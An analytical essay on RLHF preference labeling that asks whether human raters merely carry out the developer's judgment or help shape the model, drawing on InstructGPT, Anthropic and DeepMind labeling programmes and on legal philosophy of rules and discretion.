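# Are AI Raters the Developer's Instruments or Constituents? How Far Labeling Guidelines Constrain Human Judgment

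## How preference labeling works and the two views of the rater

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. The model can then continue almost any passage, including both recipes and conspiracy theories. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, in part using human judgments. They pay raters (also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers) to read two or more answers to the same request and record which is better. Each record is a preference label. The developer uses many thousands of these labels to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

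Raters judge partly by taste and partly by guidelines from the developer, the organisation that trains the model and pays for the labels. These guidelines include written instructions, worked examples and rulings on awkward cases. One view is that a rater who applies them only passes on the developer's judgment, so the developer is the model's sole principal, the only party whose wishes it should serve. Another view is that the guidelines leave so much open that raters help decide what the model becomes, and so may have some claim to count as parties too.

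### One request from a tired user

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known public account of a labeling programme. It describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user types in), and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. The contractors then compared answers to 33,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors wrote the rest.

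In an example from *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), the prompt is a message from a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the developer can draw several answers to the same prompt. The example gives four hypothetical answers. An alarming answer tells the user to see a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. A soothing answer says the user is healthy and recommends rest and sleep. A gentle referral also advises seeing a doctor, and promises that the doctor will soon put things right. The last answer offers help and asks the user questions.

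A good answer here would be accurate, refer the user to an expert, and reassure someone who may be anxious. None of the four answers is best on all three. A rater who puts accuracy first will reject the soothing answer, since nobody can tell from one sentence that a stranger is well, and may tolerate the alarming one, whose diagnoses are at least possible. A rater who cares more about not frightening the user will rank the alarming answer near the bottom. The gentle referral is slightly less accurate, since the doctor may not fix anything, but it leaves the user calmer, and the rater has to decide whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

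In OpenAI's interface, the rater first scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked some yes-or-no boxes, including one for harmful advice. The rater then ranked all the answers, which numbered between four and nine. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each, so all six comparisons about the tired user would probably come from one person.

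Only the rater's ranking of the answers goes into training. Buyl and colleagues point out that a choice between two answers does not show the reason for it, or how the rater balanced one principle against another. Even when researchers ask for reasons, they may not train on them. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared research reports and had to write down the main factor behind each decision, but the researchers used those notes only for auditing and quality control.

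The next step turns orderings into numbers. Most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_0$ are two answers to it, and $y_1 \succ y_0$ means that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$. The reward model gives answer $y$ the score $r(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $P$ is the probability of the preference, given the prompt. If the gentle referral scores 1.5 and the alarming answer 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that a rater will choose the gentle referral about 73% of the time. That probability would be 50% with a gap of 0 and about 95% with a gap of 3.

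During training, the raters' choices are known and the scores are not, so the developer adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. This means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. The result depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

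The formula also has no term for who did the judging. Suppose three raters compare the gentle referral with the alarming answer, and two choose the gentle referral. The best fit is a probability of two thirds, which means a gap of about 0.69. The reward model ends up with the same gap whether the raters hold firm and opposed views about frightening patients or all found the call too close and more or less guessed.

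In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used 31,000 customer prompts for this and no human labels at all. Leaving out an optional term that preserves older skills, the quantity to maximise is the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

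where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the model as it stood before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, and $\beta$, which OpenAI set at 0.02, fixes its weight. Without the penalty the model could wander off into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the preference labels directly, which leaves the rater's part as it was.

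So a ranking of replies to one tired user can affect what the model tells people with headaches or rashes whose messages no rater saw. This is why it matters whose judgment the ranking reflects.

### Whose preferences the model learns

Ouyang and colleagues address this question under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" and name several groups. The first is the contractors, who "directly produce the data". They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they disagreed with one another on roughly a quarter of comparisons. The second is the researchers themselves, who write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to those of OpenAI, since they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers also had an influence, because the model was trained on their prompts. Many of those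 customers came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees and their networks.

The instrument view, on which raters only carry out the developer's judgment, relies on the researchers' sentence about themselves. OpenAI's staff could not rank answers to 33,000 prompts, but they could rank a sample, look for contractors whose rankings resembled theirs, instruct them, and correct them when they strayed. OpenAI also set the contractors' priorities. When labeling training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness; for the final evaluations, OpenAI reversed the order. The same contractor might therefore have had to rank the same four health answers one way for training and another way for evaluation.

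This view is compatible with raters making choices. If an employer asks an assistant to book a decent hotel, the assistant chooses the hotel, but the booking is still the employer's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes a label can serve and calls this one extension, in which raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Its distinguishing feature is the designers' right to overrule raters. If the designers think a rater got a case wrong, they have no reason to let the label stand.

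Defenders of the constituent view, which holds that raters' own judgment shapes the model enough to make them parties to it, can answer that raters extend the developer's judgment only where the developer has one. Very likely nobody at OpenAI had an opinion on how much fright an honest warning to a tired stranger justifies until a contractor had to rank the answers. The contractor had to form that judgment, and because most comparisons had a single rater, there was usually no second rater's choice to check it against. The developer's right to overrule means little for labels it never examines. OpenAI's written evaluation instructions ended, after several paragraphs on trade-offs, by telling the contractors to use their "best judgment".

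Some researchers want that judgment. Coyne quotes a 2022 paper in which researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* gave its raters four criteria and deliberately set no weights among them, to capture how people trade the criteria off. It is hard to describe these raters as applying their employer's weighting when the employer chose not to set one.

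Coyne takes the InstructGPT passage as a clear case of extension, but quotes only the sentence about the researchers and omits the one just before it about the contractors. The full passage favours neither view. Ouyang and colleagues thought the preferences came from both groups but did not know in what proportion, and they called for more study of how different instructions change the labels and, through them, the model. They also declined to say that contractors, researchers or customers were the right source of preferences, which is a separate question from whether they were the actual source.

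### Influence, discretion and standing

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. Do raters affect the model, so that different judgments would have produced a different model? Do they have discretion to decide cases that the guidelines leave unsettled? And do they have standing, a claim to be heard about what the model becomes?

Influence is the easiest to establish. Raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The contractors' demonstrations and labels made that difference. It is less clear that the choice of contractors mattered. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted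 the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of contractors in the remaining group with 69.6%. One group could apparently have replaced another with little effect on the results. But all five had passed the same selection and worked from the same instructions, so the small gap may be due to the guidelines, the selection of contractors, or tastes that most people share.

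The composition of the pool can matter much more than that. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters with the least consistent answers from two existing datasets. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These are changes in labels, and they don't show how much a finished model would change. They also suggest that part of what raters contribute may be noise that expresses nobody's judgment, which would be awkward for the constituent view.

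A rater can influence a model without exercising discretion. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A rater who checks that constraint produces a label that trains the model, but makes no judgment of their own. A rater can also exercise discretion without influencing the model, because the developer may throw away a batch from the first week of a project however carefully the rater thought about it. Lambert expects developers to discard more of the early batches than of later ones, and thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

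Discretion also does not give raters standing. Buyl and colleagues, who define alignment discretion as the latitude annotators have in deciding which behaviour is better, compare raters with judges applying broad principles to cases no legislator foresaw. The comparison is a good one, and it counts against quickly inferring that raters are constituents because they have discretion. A judge may have wide discretion in a hard case, but it belongs to the office, and nobody thinks it entitles the judge to a personal share in making the law. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has any authority just by being a rater, but thinks a group could acquire some if it were a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agreed, at least implicitly, to treat its decisions as binding. OpenAI's contractors met neither condition. OpenAI had picked them partly for agreeing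 with its researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues state that the group did not represent the people the model would affect.

People with no influence over a model may still have a claim to be heard on how it behaves. Patients with chronic fatigue perhaps have a better claim than any rater to be heard on how a model should answer someone who is tired all the time, even if none of them has ever labeled anything. An argument that raters have such a claim needs a premise beyond how much discretion they have, such as the terms on which they work or the people they can speak for.

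### What developers disclose in 2026

Developers publish little about their current labeling, so the public evidence on influence and discretion comes largely from 2022 papers and open datasets. Lambert counts preference data collection among the most opaque parts of the procedure and, as of 2026, knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods.

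People still do this work. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has one paragraph on crowd workers, whom the company engages through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The paragraph covers pay and working conditions in general terms but doesn't mention guidelines or the number of workers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning but gives no further detail about it. Google's training summary for Gemini (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* likewise list "human-preference data".

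Outside pressure has not changed much so far. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though many of the indicators had also been revised. One point is for publishing the instructions given to the people who produce training data. Google scored zero on that point in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of the same project. It also scored zero on disclosing where its human data come from and how it treats the workers. Google said it withheld the sources because such detail could help attackers. It said its practice includes giving workers "verified instructions", but it did not show any.

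Two changes since 2022 make it risky to apply the InstructGPT findings to current practice. Developers now use AI models for part of the judging, and Lambert reports that nobody outside the developers knows the balance between human and AI labels for the latest models. Human raters could have less influence than before, or their influence could be concentrated on the difficult cases. Developers also commonly buy labels through a vendor, which puts another company between the people who write the guidelines and the raters who apply them. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, in which the developer and vendor agree on instructions and the labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, with the first weeks spent on calibration.

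Academic reporting is also incomplete. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of natural language processing papers from 2018 to 2025, found that researchers often leave out how they trained and paid their raters and how they checked the labels. The survey warns against assuming that unreported practices didn't happen. Likewise, a developer that publishes no guidelines may have very long ones. Lambert describes the usual documents as intricate, with extensive detail on corner cases and priorities.

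## Deciding what a rater's label is for

A developer has to decide what its labels are for before it hires raters or writes guidelines. Coyne thinks developers rarely state this purpose, and distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may stand in for the developer, which Coyne calls extension. They may instead supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their verdict counts because of the people they represent. Each purpose calls for different raters, questions and checks, so a programme's design gives some clue to its purpose even when the developer never states one.

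### Three reasons to follow a label

Suppose a developer's researchers would rank the soothing reply to the tired user first, and a rater ranks it last. If labels are meant to extend the researchers' judgment, the rater has made a mistake, because the researchers' view is the standard. But if labels are meant as evidence, the researchers have a reason to reconsider their own ranking. When the rater is a doctor who knows that lasting tiredness can be a sign of diabetes, ignoring the label would be irrational. The researchers may still overrule the doctor, but they need better evidence.

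Evidence about opinion can come from two kinds of rater. Some raters know what a group thinks, as an experienced nurse may know what patients in general find alarming. Others have no special knowledge but are part of a sample that resembles the community, and in that case the evidence is the sample's answers taken together.

If raters have authority, their labels give the researchers a reason to act even without changing what the researchers believe, much as a losing party accepts an election result it thinks foolish. Coyne describes such raters as a sort of "mini-legislature". One objection is that a rater who says which answer is more harmful is giving evidence about harm. Coyne replies that many questions are so open, and the cases so hard, that raters settle the answer rather than discover it. Another objection is that raters answer to the developer and so can't have authority over it.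 Coyne points out that governments create independent agencies and leave them to decide. This shows that the arrangement is possible, though a statute usually backs an agency, while a developer can discard a batch of labels without telling anyone.

Coyne's advice on design, applied to the tired user, comes out roughly as follows.

| Purpose | Who should judge | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
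|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People whose rankings resemble the developer's | Which answer best fits our policy on health questions? | Agreement with the developer's labels and among raters | Majority label |
| Evidence about a fact | Doctors, or others who know the subject | Given what you know, could these illnesses cause tiredness? | Agreement among raters | Usually the majority label |
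| Evidence about opinion | A sample of the community, or people who know its views | Would most people find this answer frightening? | Neither agreement nor the developer's labels | The share of raters giving each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the model be allowed to answer like this? | Neither agreement nor the developer's labels | A fair voting rule, perhaps majority |

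Agreement among raters is a sensible check when they should all reach the same answer, such as the developer's view or a medical fact. When the aim is to learn what the public thinks, disagreement is part of the finding, and removing dissenters distorts the result. Coyne would also drop gold labels in such surveys, which are labels the developer fixes in advance to test raters. That seems too strict when raters are predicting other people's opinions. If a nurse says that most patients would find the alarming answer frightening, the developer can check by asking a few hundred patients. Gold labels also don't always indicate extension, contrary to what Coyne suggests, because doctors could write them to test medical knowledge.

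The argument for majority voting on facts goes back to a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet. If $n$ raters (an odd number) judge independently and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each rater is independently right with probability $p=0.7$, the majority of three raters is right about 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 92%. With $p=0.4$, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one rater. So if most lay raters wrongly believe that a tired stranger only needs sleep, hiring more of them makes the label less reliable.

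### What four programmes asked of their raters

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension, and OpenAI's hiring mostly supports this reading. Ouyang and colleagues ranked answers and flagged sensitive text themselves, then looked for contractors who agreed with them, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. But they also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech for, because they wanted a team that covered many groups and could not legally hire by demographics. Here the researchers were seeking knowledge they lacked. They did so again when they asked contractors to infer what each prompt's writer had wanted, since the researchers' own view is not the standard for what a customer meant.

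Coyne allows for such cases. A developer may want raters to track something outside itself, such as actual harm or a community's standards, and it should then choose raters who are good at tracking it. This is reasonable, but it makes extension hard to refute, because one can redescribe almost any search for evidence as extending the developer's wish for good evidence. A better test is whether the researchers reconsider or simply correct the label when a competent rater disagrees with them.

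Anthropic's researchers gave their raters much more room. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they wanted to find out whether their training techniques worked, "not to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about the same return on investment as a smaller, closely checked dataset. They picked workers by reading their conversations with the model, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not filter them for agreement. They later found that researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time.

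Coyne classifies this programme as evidence, which fits better than the alternatives. A developer seeking extension would probably have retrained or replaced workers who agreed with it so rarely. But the labels had clear weaknesses as evidence. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, and each worker chose between answers in their own conversation, so the crowd did not vote on each pair. Workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. On a separate test, the reward model made three confident errors, each time scoring a misleading answer that sounded thorough above an admission of ignorance. Such a model might well score the alarming reply, with its list of diagnoses, above the one that asks the tired user questions.

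Sparrow, a DeepMind system that answers questions in conversation, is harder to classify. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 short rules and asked raters about each one separately. Under one rule, Sparrow must not give medical advice and should suggest seeing a doctor instead, though it may discuss general questions about medicine. The gentle referral probably follows this rule, but the soothing reply probably breaks it, because telling a stranger they are healthy is a medical opinion. Coyne treats Sparrow's labels as evidence because whether an answer breaks a rule seems objective.

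DeepMind itself decided that giving medical advice was a fault, and consulted an in-house legal expert on the wording. Raters began with five to ten practice tasks for which Glaese and colleagues supplied the correct answers, and the researchers used data only from raters who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. This looks a lot like teaching people to reproduce the researchers' reading of the rules.

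The best support for Coyne's classification is a published discussion among the researchers. One objected that a Sparrow answer assumed the user was female, then withdrew the objection after a colleague reread the exchange. Another researcher found a different flaw. People who correct themselves like this accept that they can misapply a rule, so they would have reason to listen to a dissenting rater too.

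For authority, Coyne turns to a system that classifies online comments as toxic or not. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a program that predicts how individual raters would judge a comment and lets its operator choose which groups make up the jury. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the non-white representation of the underlying dataset and changed about 14% of the classifications.

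Even here the moderators' reasons were mixed. When 16 of them explained their choices, seven cited a group's experience or knowledge of the issue, which is a reason to treat its members as witnesses. Six cited marginalisation or historical harm, which is closer to a claim that the group deserves a say. The operator also keeps control by choosing the jurors. Gordon and colleagues warn that selecting racist jurors will produce a racist model. A government that could handpick its legislature in this way would hardly be bound by it. The program also predicts the jurors' votes from labels they gave on other comments, instead of asking them to vote.

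### What developers have said since 2024

Recent statements are clearer about who writes the rules than about what raters' labels are for. In 2024 OpenAI announced the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and said it intended researchers and AI trainers working on RLHF to use it as guidelines. This makes the trainers' labeling an extension of the company's judgment, because they apply a document its staff wrote.

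According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, people from several departments approve the final text, and public feedback has led to many changes. The post lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as the people the Model Spec is meant to help, but does not include raters. OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone cannot settle trade-offs between values, so people need explicit rules that they can debate.

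On this approach, any influence the public has is on the document, not the labels. Glaese and colleagues similarly hoped to let users and affected groups help shape Sparrow's rules, although only legal and subject experts advised on the original set. Coyne discusses Collective Constitutional AI, a variant in which a representative outside body chooses the principles and an AI model applies them. If human raters applied the principles instead, they would be extending the judgment of that body, and any authority would belong to it.

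In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained the starting model on human labels for helpfulness only and had an AI model, rather than raters, judge harmlessness by written principles. Anthropic has kept its system-card passage on crowd workers almost unchanged since at least May 2025, judging by a quotation from the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 on ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' published terms. The passage does not show what the labels are for, since a company could collect preferences for any of Coyne's purposes.

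Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing its instructions to raters. The assessors knew of the instructions in its older research papers but could not tell whether Anthropic still used them. The 2022 decision to let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant may therefore be weak evidence of how the company collects labels now.

### Why the purposes clash

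Coyne calls a mixture of extension and authority "flatly inconsistent". Raters have authority only if their judgment is independent of the developer's wishes. A developer removes that independence when it hires people for agreeing with it, trains them on its worked examples and overrules them when they deviate. Evidence and authority can coexist, however. In an example Coyne borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court selects jurors at random.

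The inconsistency arises only within a single question. A developer could strictly enforce a rule against diagnosing strangers and let a representative panel decide how much a model may frighten them. Legislatures similarly work within constitutions. But the developer cannot consistently let the panel decide that question and then replace its members until they give the answer the developer wants.

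Programmes that mix purposes carelessly can fail in three ways, which may overlap. One is what Coyne calls self-defeat, where one part of a design undermines another. A developer might recruit raters to learn a community's standards and then drop those who disagree with the developer's staff. One of Coyne's published examples is the Slack channel that Anthropic kept with its workers, where discussion of hard cases would have diluted the workers' own judgment. But Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems. For instance, workers reported that one kind of model responded slowly, and Anthropic raised the pay accordingly. Coyne's example is weak unless the problems also included disputes about labels.

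Fragmentation happens when raters cannot tell whose standard to apply, so each adopts a different one. When judging replies to the tired user, one rater might guess at company policy, another might consider the medical facts, and a third might go by taste. The reward model would then be trained on answers to three different questions. Coyne suggests that this partly explains the low agreement between raters reported in the literature, but has no measurements to show it.

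His example is an OpenAI instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". It looks less vague in context, since the document defines all three words at length. All 19 contractors who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. But raters can all find the instructions clear and still apply different standards, and the document itself uses more than one. When answers are similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, raters are told to judge which is more likely to harm the end user, a question of fact. In borderline cases, they are told to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which depends on their own preferences.

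Misattribution is a mismatch between what a developer tells the public about its labels and how it collects them. Coyne worries that if a model gives the tired user harmful advice, a company could shift responsibility to its expert or representative raters, even though its own staff chose them, wrote their rules and corrected their labels. Gordon and colleagues foresee that platforms may be tempted to use juries to avoid blame in the same way, and insist that the organisation remains responsible. So when a developer describes its raters as constituents, it's worth checking who could overrule them.

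### Between instrument and constituent

Using a label to extend the researchers' judgment treats the rater as an instrument, and giving the label authority treats the rater as a constituent in a strong sense. Using it as evidence fits neither view. A doctor whose label changes the researchers' minds has done more than carry out their judgment, but isn't entitled to have the label followed if better evidence turns up.

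Ordinary raters meet neither of Coyne's conditions for authority, which are a representative pool and the developer's consent. Anthropic's 2022 workers came closest to having the developer's consent, because the researchers let them interpret the central terms, but about 20 prolific workers are not a representative sample of the public. Sparrow's raters all lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as a first language and had university degrees. A jury-learning panel can be more diverse, but whoever chose its members can overturn its verdict by choosing a different panel.

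The remaining case is a rater who must weigh honesty against causing alarm when the developer has no view, there is no fact to find, and nobody has given the rater standing to decide. If the rater tries to guess what the researchers would say, Coyne can still call it extension. If the rater decides independently, none of the three purposes gives the developer a reason to follow the label, but the developer still trains the model on it. Coyne's scheme explains when a developer ought to heed raters but doesn't measure how often they decide things on their own.

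### Choosing a purpose for each question

Coyne advises developers to start with what would make an answer correct. If the facts settle it, the developer should seek evidence from people who know them. If a community's attitudes settle it, as with offensive language, the developer needs evidence of those attitudes. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and neither facts nor attitudes settle the answer, the developer has to choose between extension and authority.

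Property rights favour extension, at least on matters of style. The company owns the model and has its reputation at stake, so Coyne would let it choose between an excited tone and a neutral one. Accountability also favours extension, because a company that makes the decision remains responsible for it. Legitimacy favours authority when the stakes for the public are high, because a few designers have no mandate to decide for everyone. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won the 2020 US presidential election, but would seek public input on whether a model should state it or decline to answer.

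Coyne treats the accuracy of a medication dose as a matter for evidence because designers know no more about it than raters do. But most raters know no more than designers either, so the question calls for pharmacists. The tired user's message needs several kinds of judgment. Doctors can say what tiredness may indicate, a survey can measure how many people a mention of brain tumours would frighten, and the company can decide how warm to sound. The contested question is how much fright an honest warning justifies. Property rights and legitimacy conflict on that question, and Coyne has no rule for ranking them.

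He recommends separate pipelines for different qualities, each with its own raters and checks. Somebody then has to weigh the results against one another. In OpenAI's programme, the contractor did this by ranking whole answers. Glaese and colleagues trained separate reward models for preferences and for rules, put their scores on a common scale and added them up, so the researchers set the balance. They see an advantage in a developer being able to reweight the rules after collecting the labels. Separate pipelines would thus return to the developer much of the discretion that raters have when they rank whole answers. Coyne replies that the three purposes apply to the weighting too, so a developer could put it to a representative panel, though none of the four programmes did.

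## Writing guidelines: why rules leave cases undecided

A developer that wants raters to apply its judgment has to put that judgment into words, and developers differ in how much effort they put into doing so. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, gave raters a short document that defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Commercial guidelines can be far longer. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that any document, however long or carefully written, leaves its readers something to decide.

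### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that a word has open texture if there could be a case in which neither people's established use of the word nor the facts of the case determine whether it applies. Waismann imagined finding a cat in the next room that later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our use of "cat" doesn't settle whether this animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because nobody has ever needed to decide.

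Some strange cases that leave a word's meaning undecided have already occurred. Shapiro and Roberts borrow the example of "mother" from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once doctors could separate the two roles, the word no longer settled which woman was the mother. A guideline about protecting "the user" could become unclear in a similar way. It is clear enough when a person types every message, but if an AI agent sends the message on someone's behalf, raters may not know whether the user is the agent, the person or the company that runs the agent.

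Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which he thought more accurate rules could fix. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. A developer can likewise replace "a long answer" with "an answer of more than 300 words". More accurate rules cannot fix open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the next gap in them will appear.

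*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had read, and prefers Wittgenstein's version. In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher shows a pupil how to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that this continues the series in the same way. The teacher's examples don't rule this out, since none of them went past 1000. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misread the explanation too.

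Wittgenstein still thought rules could guide people. Most pupils told to keep adding 2 write 1002 after 1000 without interpreting the rule, because their training has given them the same habits as everyone else. So when forty contractors apply the word "truthful" in the same way, their agreement comes only partly from the guidelines. It also comes from sharing a language and much of their education.

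### The vehicle in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the same problem central to the theory of law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart calls the plain cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because whoever applies the rule must first decide whether roller skates, for example, are vehicles, and that decision is "not dictated to him".

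*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's later book *The Concept of Law*, gives a reason that does not depend on language. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they do not fully know what they want. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful has put quiet ahead of drivers' convenience, but has not considered whether quiet also matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Whoever decides that case also makes the rule's aim more definite.

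This supports the view that raters are constituents, because it explains why a developer might have no opinion on how to weigh honesty against fright until a rater has to rank the answers. If the developer then trains on the rater's choice, the rater has decided part of the developer's aim.

### Purposes and principles

Hart's American critic Lon Fuller thought this account relied too much on the meanings of single words. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asks what happens if local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule excludes it. Fuller also imagines a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but was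 still awake. Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the man who was awake, free the sleeper, and still be faithful to the law. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone fixes a core, and had little quarrel with the penumbra.

Considering a rule's purpose can help raters decide an unclear case, but it can also make them doubt a case that seemed clear. Under Sparrow's rule against medical advice, a rater unsure whether "you are healthy" counts as advice can reason that it might stop a sick person from seeking help, and mark it down. But when a parent asks what to do about a choking child, a sensible rater would prefer instructions to hit the child between the shoulder blades over a suggestion to see a doctor, even though the instructions are medical advice on any ordinary reading.

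Purposes can also conflict. Fuller notes that a noisy car must stay out of the park whether the rule protects quiet or pedestrians' safety. A bicycle is quiet but can knock someone over, so whether it is allowed depends on the rule's purpose. A developer might ban medical advice to protect users from mistakes or to protect itself from lawsuits. A careful answer about diabetes could help the user but add to the developer's legal risk, and a rater who doesn't know which purpose matters more has to guess.

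In *The Model of Rules*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) criticised Hart on different grounds. He distinguished rules, which either decide a case or have no bearing on it, from principles, which have weight and can be outweighed by other principles. In 1889 a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. The law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that principles still bind judges when no rule decides a case, and that judges have to weigh them and can do so wrongly.

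If this is true of raters, a gap in the guidelines does not leave them free to choose as they like. OpenAI's contractors had ranked principles to fall back on. But judges can learn how much weight a principle carries from a long record of published decisions, while a rater may have only a few worked examples and a chat room. Two conscientious raters could try to weigh honesty against avoiding alarm as the developer would, reach opposite answers, and have almost no evidence about which was right.

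### Which kind of discretion raters have

Dworkin also distinguishes three meanings of "discretion", which are useful for testing how much discretion raters have. Sometimes the word means only that applying a standard takes judgment. For example, when a lieutenant orders a sergeant to pick the five most experienced soldiers, the sergeant has to work out who they are. Nearly every rater has this much discretion, since it takes judgment to tell whether an answer is truthful or amounts to medical advice. This fits easily with the instrument view, because the standard is still the developer's and a rater can misapply it.

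People also speak of discretion when nobody will review a decision. A baseball umpire may be wrong about whether the runner or the ball reached second base first, but the call stands. No rater in the programmes described so far formally had such authority, but when a single contractor judged a pair, as was usual for InstructGPT, and nobody rechecked the label, it was in effect final. When a developer gives the same pair to several raters and follows the majority, no single rater's label is final even in practice. Raters' discretion in this sense therefore depends largely on the developer's budget for checking.

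A person has discretion in Dworkin's strong sense when no standard set by the authority in charge controls the decision. For example, a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take any five soldiers. Others can call the sergeant's choice foolish or unfair, but not disobedient. The view that raters are constituents requires this kind of discretion, because without it the rater is still trying to meet someone else's standard.

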